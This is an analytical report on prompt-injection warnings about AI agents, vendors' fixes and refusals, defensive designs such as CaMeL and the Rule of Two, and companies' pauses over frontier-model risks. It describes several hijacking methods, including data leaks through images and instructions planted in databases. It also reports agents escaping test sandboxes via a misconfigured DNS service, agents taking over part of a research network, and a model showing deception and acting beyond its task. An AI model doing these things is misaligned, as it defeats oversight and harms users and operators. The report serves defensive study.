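In January 2026, *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026) forecast a "Challenger disaster" in coding-agent security within a year. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, partly because its managers had grown used to risks that had not yet killed anyone. Willison took the comparison from Rehberger's essay on the normalisation of deviance and applied it to himself, because he was letting coding agents run with almost unlimited access to his computer and felt safer each time nothing went wrong. In the worst case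 he imagined, a worm would infect programmers' computers and add itself to the software packages they publish.

Willison wrote that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing attack, and "every six months it doesn't happen". In an article he shared the previous September (Willison, 2025), he had worried that people might not take the danger seriously until somebody stole millions of dollars.

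In May 2026 Willison thought Google's new agent, Gemini Spark, could become a top candidate for the disaster "that we still haven't seen", because people would connect it to a lot of sensitive data. On 8 August he repeated the forecast and said he would "dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of this year".

Cat Wu of Anthropic said in a public interview that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" on Claude Code, and Thariq Shihipar, also of Anthropic, suggested that the company's August announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Later that month, Rehberger bypassed auto mode, showing that some attacks still worked.

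The disaster Willison predicted had not happened by early December, and he doesn't appear to have discussed the forecast since August. Two events in 2026 came close, the Cline release and the Hugging Face break-in, but the Cline release did little damage and the break-in involved no outside attacker. Willison evidently counted neither, because he was still waiting for the disaster in May, after the Cline release, and in August, after the break-in.

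He also predicted in January that 2026 would be the year "we're finally going to solve sandboxing", which would have removed much of the danger. In August he was still looking for a productive way to run agents without access to anything they could harm.

### Why the known losses are small

Under-reporting probably hides some attacks, because victims may not notice them. Without Meta's notice to Maine, the public would have known about only a handful of famous Instagram accounts rather than 20,225. But under-reporting is a weaker explanation for the absence of very large losses, because somebody who lost millions of dollars would be likely to sue, claim on insurance or call the police, and the news would probably get out.

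A shortage of attackers explains more. Google's scan found few serious attempts, even though researchers had been publishing working demonstrations for three years. Criminals also have easier methods. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that thieves had used Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models to run their attacks for about $25 per scan, according to the security company Gambit. Someone who can direct their own agent at a badly protected shop has less reason to spend weeks getting past the defences of someone else's agent. This could change quickly if more agents can make payments, and the pages Zscaler found suggest that some criminals are already testing the idea.

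Better models partly explain why criminals caused little documented harm in 2026, when Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted most of the attacks in their makers' tests. But criminals caused no documented loss in 2023 and 2024 even though researchers easily hijacked ChatGPT and Bing Chat, so better models can't explain those years. Newer models also remain vulnerable in some tasks, such as payments. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale got nine of ten frontier models to bypass a user's own rules and lift a spending cap, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

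The remaining possibility is that the researchers exaggerated. Many of them work for companies that sell protection, but their technical claims have held up very well, as the table shows. However, they expected more harm than has occurred. More than three years after Tramèr predicted a disaster, the clearest criminal success is still the Cline release.

Rehberger would be right to reply that a year without known attacks doesn't prove a product safe, since Perplexity's and Microsoft's products had serious flaws during years when nobody is known to have exploited them. But a warning can't be proved wrong unless it has a deadline. Willison set one for his, and with less than four weeks left, his prediction looks likely to be wrong.

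## Why some warnings changed products and others did not

Researchers' technical claims have mostly proved correct, so errors in the warnings can't explain why vendors acted on some and not others. The table compares 13 cases. Each date is when the vendor learned of the flaw or, if that isn't public, when the researchers published it.

| Warning | Response | Delay | Reason the vendor gave |
|---|---|---|---|
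| Bing Chat leaks text through images (April 2023) | Fixed | Ten weeks at most | Acknowledged the problem |
| ChatGPT leaks text through images (April 2023) | Declined, then partly mitigated | Eight months to a first check | "Won't fix" |
| A web page reads email through Zapier's plugin (May 2023) | Left to the user | Prompt | Users should approve each action |
| ChatGPT's plugin store lists risky plugins (2023) | Declined | No change | No security risk to the platform |
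| Claude runs a program from a web page (October 2024) | Left to the user | No change | A disclaimer already covered the risk |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot (January 2025) | Fixed | Five months | None known; the finder blamed the flaw's novelty |
| Claude Code leaks data through approved commands (May 2025) | Fixed | 11 days | Rated the flaw high severity |
| Cline leaks data through images (May 2025) | Declined | No fix after 90 days | No reply |
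| Comet gives away a user's account (July 2025) | Partly mitigated | Two days to a first, incomplete fix | An "unexplored attack surface" |
| Claude uploads files to an attacker (October 2025) | Declined, then accepted | Still open in March 2026 | A model safety issue, then a "process hiccup" |
| Superhuman leaks email (January 2026) | Fixed | Quick | Treated it as a priority |
| Copilot for Word copies hidden instructions (March 2026) | Partly mitigated | Incomplete after 144 days | None known |
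| MCP software kits run any command (April 2026) | Declined | No change | "Expected" behaviour; developers must check |

Researchers chose which of these cases to publicise, and fixes made quietly get little attention, so the table can't show how often vendors act. Comparing similar cases is a better way to find out why vendors act.

### Comparing similar cases

Microsoft stopped the Bing Chat leak by limiting where the browser could load pictures from. It had much less success with the flaw in Copilot for Word, probably because ordinary code could not close it. Copilot has to read source documents and write text based on them, so no list of approved addresses can stop it from copying hidden instructions. The Claude Code and Superhuman flaws resembled the Bing Chat leak, since each came from a mistake in a list that engineers could correct.

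But OpenAI could have used Microsoft's remedy. Rehberger reported the same image leak to both companies a day apart, and OpenAI declined to act.

Developers responded differently to warnings partly because some fixes would have removed useful features. LangChain's maintainers removed Python from a calculator that didn't need it, but kept it in the parts meant to run programs. The risk of losing features may also explain why OpenAI was later cautious about restricting images, because plugins had come to rely on loading them from outside servers. It doesn't explain OpenAI's first refusal, when few people had plugins.

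The effect of a warning also depended on who was responsible for the flaw. In early 2026 PromptArmor publicised two leaks that worked through automatic web requests. Superhuman controlled its whole product and fixed its leak for everyone. The OpenClaw leak arose from the interaction between an agent and a messaging service, and the remedy reached only the owners who edited a settings file. OpenClaw was also only a few months old, which may have contributed to the difference.

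Anthropic's handling of two reports from Rehberger in 2025 suggests that the scope of a bug bounty program affects whether a company considers a report. Anthropic fixed the Claude Code flaw in 11 days but closed the upload report within an hour as out of scope. It later accepted that the upload route was in scope, but the route was still open more than four months after that. Payment mattered less, since Anthropic paid Ayush Paul nothing and still fixed the flaw he found.

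Publicity had mixed effects. OpenAI removed the Chat with Code plugin within hours of a story reaching the front page of Hacker News, while other vulnerable plugins stayed in the store. Anthropic reopened the upload report after Rehberger published it. But Google left Jules vulnerable to invisible text for months after he publicised the weakness.

Competition probably affects when companies launch products, but there is little evidence that it affects how they respond to security reports. In the summer of 2025, Perplexity released its Comet browser, while Anthropic, competing in the same market, limited its Chrome agent to 1,000 users. Competition also led to useful scrutiny, since Brave found a flaw in Comet while building its own agent.

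The best-supported reasons why some warnings changed products are that an easy, deterministic fix existed and that a single party was responsible for making it. Both conditions held for OpenAI in April 2023, and it still refused to make the fix, so they make a repair more likely but don't guarantee it.

### Bounty rules and model behaviour

When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023, TechTarget reported that it excluded "issues related to the content of model prompts and responses". Such issues qualified only if they had a directly verifiable security effect on a service within scope. OpenAI reasoned that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs". That reasoning makes sense for jailbreaks, because engineers can't patch every phrasing that might produce a forbidden answer.

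Sorting vulnerability reports works less well for prompt injection, which usually involves two failures. The model follows hostile text, and the software around it then allows a harmful action. The second failure may be an ordinary bug, such as a badly chosen entry on an allow-list. If the person sorting reports notices only the first failure, the report may go to staff who train models and can't change the allow-list.

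The disclosure policy that Anthropic (2026) withdrew in May covered misconfigured systems but excluded adversarial testing of models and "content issues with model prompts and responses". The upload flaw fit both categories, because Rehberger used hostile text to exploit an overly permissive network setting. Anthropic first classified the flaw by the text that began the attack, which left nobody responsible for the setting.

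Anthropic now sends all such reports to its bug bounty. The rules it published on 7 May 2026 still exclude model content and responses, such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. They no longer exclude adversarial testing, but they don't mention prompt injection, so a researcher still can't be sure where it belongs.

Other clauses in the new rules also affect agents:

- Anthropic was preparing a broad fix for ways around Claude Code's permission requests, and warned that it would probably close new reports of them as duplicates.
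- If a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking and other software then runs those files, Anthropic considers the result the user's responsibility.
- A report that leads only to a new warning in the documentation may earn $100.
- Research previews count as "non-core" for their first month. PromptArmor published its attack on Claude Cowork two days after that product's launch as a preview.

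OpenAI made a clearer change in March 2026 by launching its *Safety Bug Bounty*, which accepts reports of outside text that can "reliably hijack" a user's agent, even if the problem isn't a conventional security vulnerability. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the safety and security teams may pass reports to each other. This directly addresses the ownership problem, because a report sent to the wrong team can still reach the right one. The program excludes jailbreaks, and the word "reliably" may also exclude attacks that work only occasionally.

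Some bug bounty exclusions are sensible. OpenAI doesn't pay for running code inside ChatGPT's sandbox, since that is what the sandbox is for. Willison notes in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* that the rules tell researchers how to check whether they have escaped it. Google's exclusions for Antigravity are more debatable. According to Willison, Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues, which made them ineligible for rewards. Google had accepted responsibility for the problem but gave outsiders less reason to look for new versions of it.

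### Two models instead of one

Researchers also proposed ways to keep untrusted text away from the model that controls the tools. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) suggested using two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison called the controller, passes material between them.

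Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store it under a label, such as $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and signals to the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then has the controller display $VAR2. Hostile text in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which can send mail.

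Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It made assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake could let untrusted text through. An attacker might also use a summary to persuade the user to copy private data onto a website.

### CaMeL

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich pointed out another weakness. If a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, the quarantined model must read the notes to find it. Hostile text in the notes could make the model return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant would then send the document to the attacker while still following the correct plan.

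Their system, CaMeL, tracks where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program. A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may see it. Bob's address is therefore labeled as coming from the notes. A policy on sending email can then block the message or ask the user to approve it. The interpreter and the policies are deterministic controls.

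*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated tools such as email and calendars. Two later papers, which promote competing designs and may not have shown CaMeL at its best, both found that its security greatly reduced its usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. The paper's own design completed 59 but was less secure. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also found that CaMeL blocked every attack but that its usefulness collapsed.

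The policies account for much of that security. *LLMbda* reports that with the policies switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one of the models tested. Some requests also defeat the separation itself. One user request, to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, in effect asked the agent to trust the file, and the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained.

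Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* credits CaMeL with resisting all known attacks. Schmidt Sciences, which helped fund the work, slightly overstates the result. Two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, although its designers considered one outside its scope, and the other resulted from how the benchmark scored answers.

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its protection weakens when agents assign work to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. Text planted in the database became part of the coordinator's request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

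Peters-Gill and colleagues then sent instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. The extra protection made the agents less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models.

Agents that operate a screen are a harder problem because they normally look at the result of each click before choosing the next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write the whole plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for an AgentDojo task. The system kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld. A hostile page couldn't add actions to the plan, but a fake cookie notice could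 still lead the agent down the wrong branch, for example to a malicious website.

CaMeL also takes time and maintenance. Tallam and Miller estimate that checking ten emails with the second model could take more than ten seconds, based on the speed of GPT-4. An organisation with hundreds of tools would have to write and update a policy for each one. Policies that often ask for approval could also cause approval fatigue.

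### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) requires less engineering. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three requires human approval or another reliable check. The rule is based partly on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more, because "change something" includes deleting files.

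An email assistant could comply with the rule by reading messages only from trusted senders, or by asking the user before it writes to anyone else. The first leaves out much of the inbox, and the second brings back approval fatigue. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly and that the rule works poorly for background tasks.

Two properties can also be enough for an attack. Cline's bug-sorting agent read strangers' reports and could run commands, but had no access to the credentials for publishing releases. However, it shared stored files with the system that held those credentials, and Khan showed that an attacker could use the files to get from the agent to that system. A developer applying the rule therefore has to consider everything an agent can reach indirectly.

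### How far products adopted the designs

There is little sign that any large vendor has built a general assistant on CaMeL. The reason may be that, by *SecureClaw*'s figures, such an assistant would fail at most of its ordinary tasks, and few customers would keep it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) takes a more modest approach, applying restrictive designs to ten kinds of application so that each agent can do its own job and little else.

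Vendors have adopted parts of these ideas. Claude Code's auto mode hides web pages and files from the classifier that judges each action, much as Willison's design hides them from the privileged model. Atlas's logged out mode and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode both fit the Rule of Two, but users have to choose them.

Meta doesn't seem to have applied its own rule consistently. Five months after publishing it, the company launched the support assistant that let hackers take over Instagram accounts. The assistant had all three properties and acted without a reliable check.

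### Official and industry advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave useful advice early. In August 2023, David C's *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* described how a hostile payment reference might make a bank's assistant send a customer's money to an attacker. It recommended treating language models like beta software, which a bank probably wouldn't trust with transactions. Martin R's *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, published the same day, suggested putting a rules-based system on top of the model to block damaging actions. The NCSC was therefore recommending deterministic controls more than two years before OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode.

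By December 2025 the NCSC's advice was firmer and more specific. David C referred developers to CaMeL and told buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He also recommended recording failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts and the early failures may reveal them.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an industry body, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. In June 2026, OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel said the problem was still unsolved (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Fogel called the trifecta and the Rule of Two helpful but incomplete. He also warned that allow-lists could make attacks easier when they already included the commands an attacker needed. Snowflake, a data company, has fixed a flaw of this kind in its Cortex agent,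 which had treated a common command as safe even though it could contain another, hostile one.

The influence of NIST, the US standards agency, is harder to trace. Tallam and Miller cite its general guidance on network security as a model for matching controls to risk. In their version, an agent could read open data freely but would have to ask before changing the user's files and pass strict checks before sending email or money. Operator and auto mode also treat risky actions more strictly, but nothing indicates that their developers got the idea from NIST.

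It is hard to find a product change that a vendor attributes to any of these bodies. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their browser agents away from banking, which fits the example given by the NCSC's David C, but they had obvious reasons of their own. Microsoft credited Rehberger for its block on data leaks through images. David C also thanked Rehberger, so the NCSC was partly passing on what researchers had found.

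Official advice may have more influence on customers, because a bank's security staff can cite it when they refuse a product. Vendors now write for these readers too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent may take.

### Warnings from companies that sell protection

Other sources of warnings besides Aim, Invariant and OX also have something to sell. Fogel works for Pillar Security, and Tallam and Miller work for SentinelAI. Three of the researchers who adapted CaMeL to computer use work for AI Sequrity Company, and one of them also worked on the multi-agent version.

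Security companies' commercial interest is a weak reason to doubt their demonstrations, which vendors could check and often confirmed, but a better reason to doubt their estimates of how many people are at risk and their choice of remedy. A security company earns nothing when a vendor removes one address from a list, but it may earn a lot if customers decide they need permanent monitoring. David C's warning about products that claim to stop prompt injection is valuable partly because the NCSC sells neither agents nor protection for them.

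Vendors have a commercial interest as well, since calling a risk the user's responsibility costs them much less than redesigning a product.

### Normalised deviance or accepted risk

Rehberger attributes much of the inaction to the normalisation of deviance, an idea he took from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. In an essay that Willison quotes, he argues that AI companies drop human oversight because "it worked last time" and then confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

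Vendors could reply that they understand the risk and have reasonably accepted it, because agents are useful and attackers have caused few known losses. If so, they would likely measure the danger, protect users where a loss would be worst, and reconsider when conditions change. If Rehberger is right, they would likely relax their precautions or rely on the same ones in riskier products, without looking for new evidence.

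Some decisions look like reasonable acceptance of risk. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic measured how badly people reviewed Claude Code's requests. OpenAI made Operator refuse bank transfers and offered Lockdown Mode to the people most likely to be targets. Small losses are also a fair reason not to rebuild every assistant around CaMeL, when doing so might remove most of what the assistant can do.

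Other decisions fit Rehberger's explanation better. Anthropic let Cowork inherit the upload route 11 weeks after he had reported it. AISI kept giving its test agents open internet access, a decision it had made for weaker models. Neither organisation had new evidence that the practice was safe. Cline's silence fits neither explanation, because a company can't weigh a risk or grow used to it if nobody reads the report.

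Vendors can therefore reasonably cite known losses when they leave out protections that need major work, but this is a weak defence for leaving easy repairs undone. It is also weaker when the vendor accepts the risk but its users would suffer most of the loss. Losses can also come long after the first warnings. David C points out that researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after websites came to depend on databases that few had protected.

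## Whether the record applies to warnings about more capable systems

The companies that released plugins and browser agents are also building much more capable models, and some of their own staff warn that people could lose control of them. Since companies shipped tools despite flaws that researchers had demonstrated, one might infer that they will press ahead despite these newer warnings too. The inference rests on four claims:

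1. Researchers correctly warned companies that attackers could hijack tool-using models.
2. Companies often released the products anyway, then repaired flaws later or left users to manage the risk.
3. The same companies, under similar pressures, will decide what to do about more capable systems.
4. Warnings about those systems are at least as easy to ignore.

Researchers' warnings were correct, but companies often released the products anyway, with some precautions, such as Anthropic's limited trial of its Chrome extension. When companies heeded a warning, they usually narrowed the product rather than giving it up. It is uncertain whether they will face similar pressures with more capable systems, and whether the newer warnings are as easy to ignore.

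### Why companies may respond in the same way

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. Competition seems to have had little effect on how vendors handled reports of hijacking, though it probably influenced when they launched products. Deciding whether to train or release a more powerful model is much more like choosing a launch date than handling a security report, so competition may have more effect on how companies respond to warnings about such models.

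Companies may also keep fixing problems after they occur. OpenAI did this even with its own test agents in July 2026, when it closed one route to the internet and resumed testing days before the Hugging Face break-in.

Safeguards have also tended to loosen as products became more useful, as when Claude Code stopped asking users to approve most actions. OpenAI makes a comparable change internally before it releases a model to the public. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains its most capable models without internet access, then lets staff use them for real work, with access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk, because it must rely less on isolation and more on the model's training and on monitoring.

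Passing the risk on to users would be harder to justify. A warning can help someone who chooses to install a browser agent, but Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests, and neither did the owners of the 15 computers that ran Claude's malicious package.

### Differences that make heeding more likely

An agent that can be hijacked does no harm through that flaw until somebody attacks it, so vendors have benefited from a shortage of attackers. A model that exceeds its instructions on its own can do harm whenever someone runs it. Its developer will often be the first to see the problem, and can't dismiss it on the grounds that criminals haven't tried to exploit it. The developer may also be a victim, as OpenAI was when its agents took control of part of its research network.

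The harm from more capable systems could also be much harder to undo. Most of the damage in the known hijackings could be reversed, for instance by withdrawing Cline's altered release, although stolen emails could not be recalled. Vendors had a fair reason to repair flaws gradually while losses were small, but they would have no such reason if a single failure could cause permanent harm.

Company policies already distinguish between the safeguards needed to deploy a model and those needed to develop one. Several include commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one with "Critical" capability must have them during development, even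 if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

### Differences that make heeding less likely

Rehberger could show Microsoft a web page that stole a secret from Bing Chat, and Microsoft's engineers could try it themselves. Such demonstrations are easy, safe and hard to dispute. Nobody can demonstrate a loss of control over a model that doesn't exist yet, and a realistic demonstration with an existing model might cause the harm it was meant to warn about. The July break-ins happened during tests meant to measure dangerous abilities. Anthropic concluded from its own incidents that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system where its models run.

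Researchers can measure some of the relevant abilities. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* pointed to tests showing that agents can find and exploit flaws in real software. But showing that a model could do something dangerous doesn't establish that it would, and a company that wants to continue can make that argument.

Vendors were also more likely to act when an easy fix existed, and warnings about more capable systems rarely come with one. The obvious remedy is alignment, or getting a model to behave as its developers intend. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI wrote in November that it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. That leaves isolation, monitoring and delay, all of which cost money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

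A single company also can't remove the danger. Microsoft could stop Bing Chat from leaking data whatever OpenAI did, but a company that stops training leaves its rivals free to continue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted this limit in a September 2026 essay. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Amodei argued democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China.

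The worst failures give companies the strongest reason to stop, but they are also the hardest to gather evidence of beforehand. Companies seem most likely to heed a warning when their own tests reveal behaviour that is worrying but not yet disastrous.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the reasons were that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back with the user (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

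*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks. Persistence is useful in an agent, so OpenAI held back an improvement that customers might have paid for. It did so because of its own tests, with no known victim. This is direct evidence against the strong form of the inference, that companies will always go ahead.

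OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that autumn. Several states were demanding explanations of the Hugging Face break-in, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The company was also short of computing capacity. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company struggling to serve existing customers may lose less by postponing a new model.

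The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*. If the new version met the release standard, the standard worked as it should. But a delay of weeks doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back a model for a year or abandon one altogether.

OpenAI had also interrupted training. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level in hacking. The company had stopped the final stage of Astra's training for two weeks. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

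A second pause followed an escape on 20 September. An agent in training exploited a badly configured DNS service, which matches website names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began checking it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after 2.5 hours, then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

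This was a far better response than in May and June, when agents had unauthorized internet access for weeks. But 2.5 hours is still much longer than the hour or so that OpenAI's rules for handling alerts allow. The company can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but that will help only if someone gives the order promptly.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, attributes slower releases to these stricter requirements. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence is insufficient. The company writes the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so outsiders can see that releases are slower but not whether the standard is high enough.

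### Warnings from inside and outside a company

The concerns about GPT-6.1 came from OpenAI's own researchers, who, unlike Rehberger, could test the model before release and did not have to get past someone sorting bug reports. They also had the advantage of an alignment test that OpenAI had made compulsory for Astra before wider use within the company (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

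Insiders' warnings have often had less effect. OpenAI launched plugins, and Perplexity launched Comet, after their own testers had found ways to attack these products. In June 2026 OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert about escaping agents. GPT-6.1 probably fared differently because it had to pass a test before OpenAI could release it, whereas no rule seems to have required the staff to stop the June test.

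Management still makes the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. If the leaders reject a warning, the public may never hear about it. Publicity made Anthropic reopen Rehberger's report on file uploads, but an employee can't easily apply the same pressure. OpenAI now lets any employee propose an incident for publication, though the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish.

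Some insiders have therefore turned to the US government. *Pacing the Frontier* asked it to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. One signatory wanted those tools ready "before we need them". The appeal supports the claim about incentives, because the signatories evidently doubted that their employers could slow down alone. According to Siddiqui, Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with his staff in September, after former researchers had issued public warnings and some employees had resigned.

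Outsiders have more influence when they hold power over the company. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer. A company would find it much harder to dismiss a government's request than to close a researcher's report as out of scope.

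### The proposed limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control.

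They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI that is "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). On this view, no amount of testing for deception would be enough by itself.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next:

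perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. A model that always gave it a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower score. Companies could use perplexity to compare very different models on the same text.

However, Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and perplexity doesn't measure that. Two models could predict text equally well even if one wrote out its reasoning much more openly. Someone would have to work out which perplexity scores are safe for which kinds of monitoring, and revise the answer as methods change.

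The proposal also doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI did not consistently enforce even the confirmation rule in its own plugin store, and enforcing a limit among rival companies in several countries would be much harder.

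David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was more suspicious of such plans. After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, and the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed slower or more carefully paced development on 12 September, he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, their promises were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour.

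OpenAI's pause later that month is a partial answer to Sacks's challenge. Altman and Brockman say it came "at a real competitive cost", and no law required it. But OpenAI paused for 11 days in response to an escape, while Sacks's challenge was about slowing down before anything goes wrong.

### The findings on cryptography

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) revealed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so engineers have to replace the affected methods instead of patching them. The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, uses different mathematics and was designed to withstand quantum computers.

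The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. This resembles coordinated disclosure, except that no single vendor can issue a fix. The secrecy is reasonable, because nobody can take back a published attack and much of the internet still has to change its cryptography. Both companies also moved up the replacement of their own cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027. They had a known remedy and controlled the systems that needed it, the same conditions that made vendors more likely to fix ordinary security flaws.

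The companies did not announce a pause in their research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a strong argument for studying weaknesses that already exist, since defenders need to learn of them first, but a weaker one for building a more dangerous model, because building it creates the danger.

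Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the findings are. The companies named no algorithm and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three US federal bodies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

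The companies probably lost little money by withholding the attacks, because neither was selling them. The episode is therefore weaker evidence than the GPT-6.1 case that a company will give up revenue for safety, but it shows that AI companies can keep a dangerous result private and coordinate with a competitor when publishing it could do lasting harm.

### What security and AI safety can learn from each other

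Companies already borrow heavily from computer security when they handle more capable models. OpenAI combines alignment, isolation, filters that block dangerous actions, and monitoring, so that a single failure should not cause harm. But layered safeguards can still fail, as when EchoLeak got past four. Extra layers help most when the same weakness can't defeat several of them.

Anthropic and OpenAI justify their tests with another lesson from cryptography, that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." The lesson applies less well to AI models because companies replace them within months, while cryptographers can attack the same method for decades. Trust in an old model doesn't automatically carry over to its successor.

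Some researchers and companies have resisted treating the two fields as one, including Rehberger, Greshake and colleagues, and OpenAI in its first bug bounty. Their objections have some merit, since engineers can remove a bad address from an allow-list but can't remove a tendency to deceive in the same way. The July break-ins nevertheless involved both fields, because agents breached real systems without any outside adversary.

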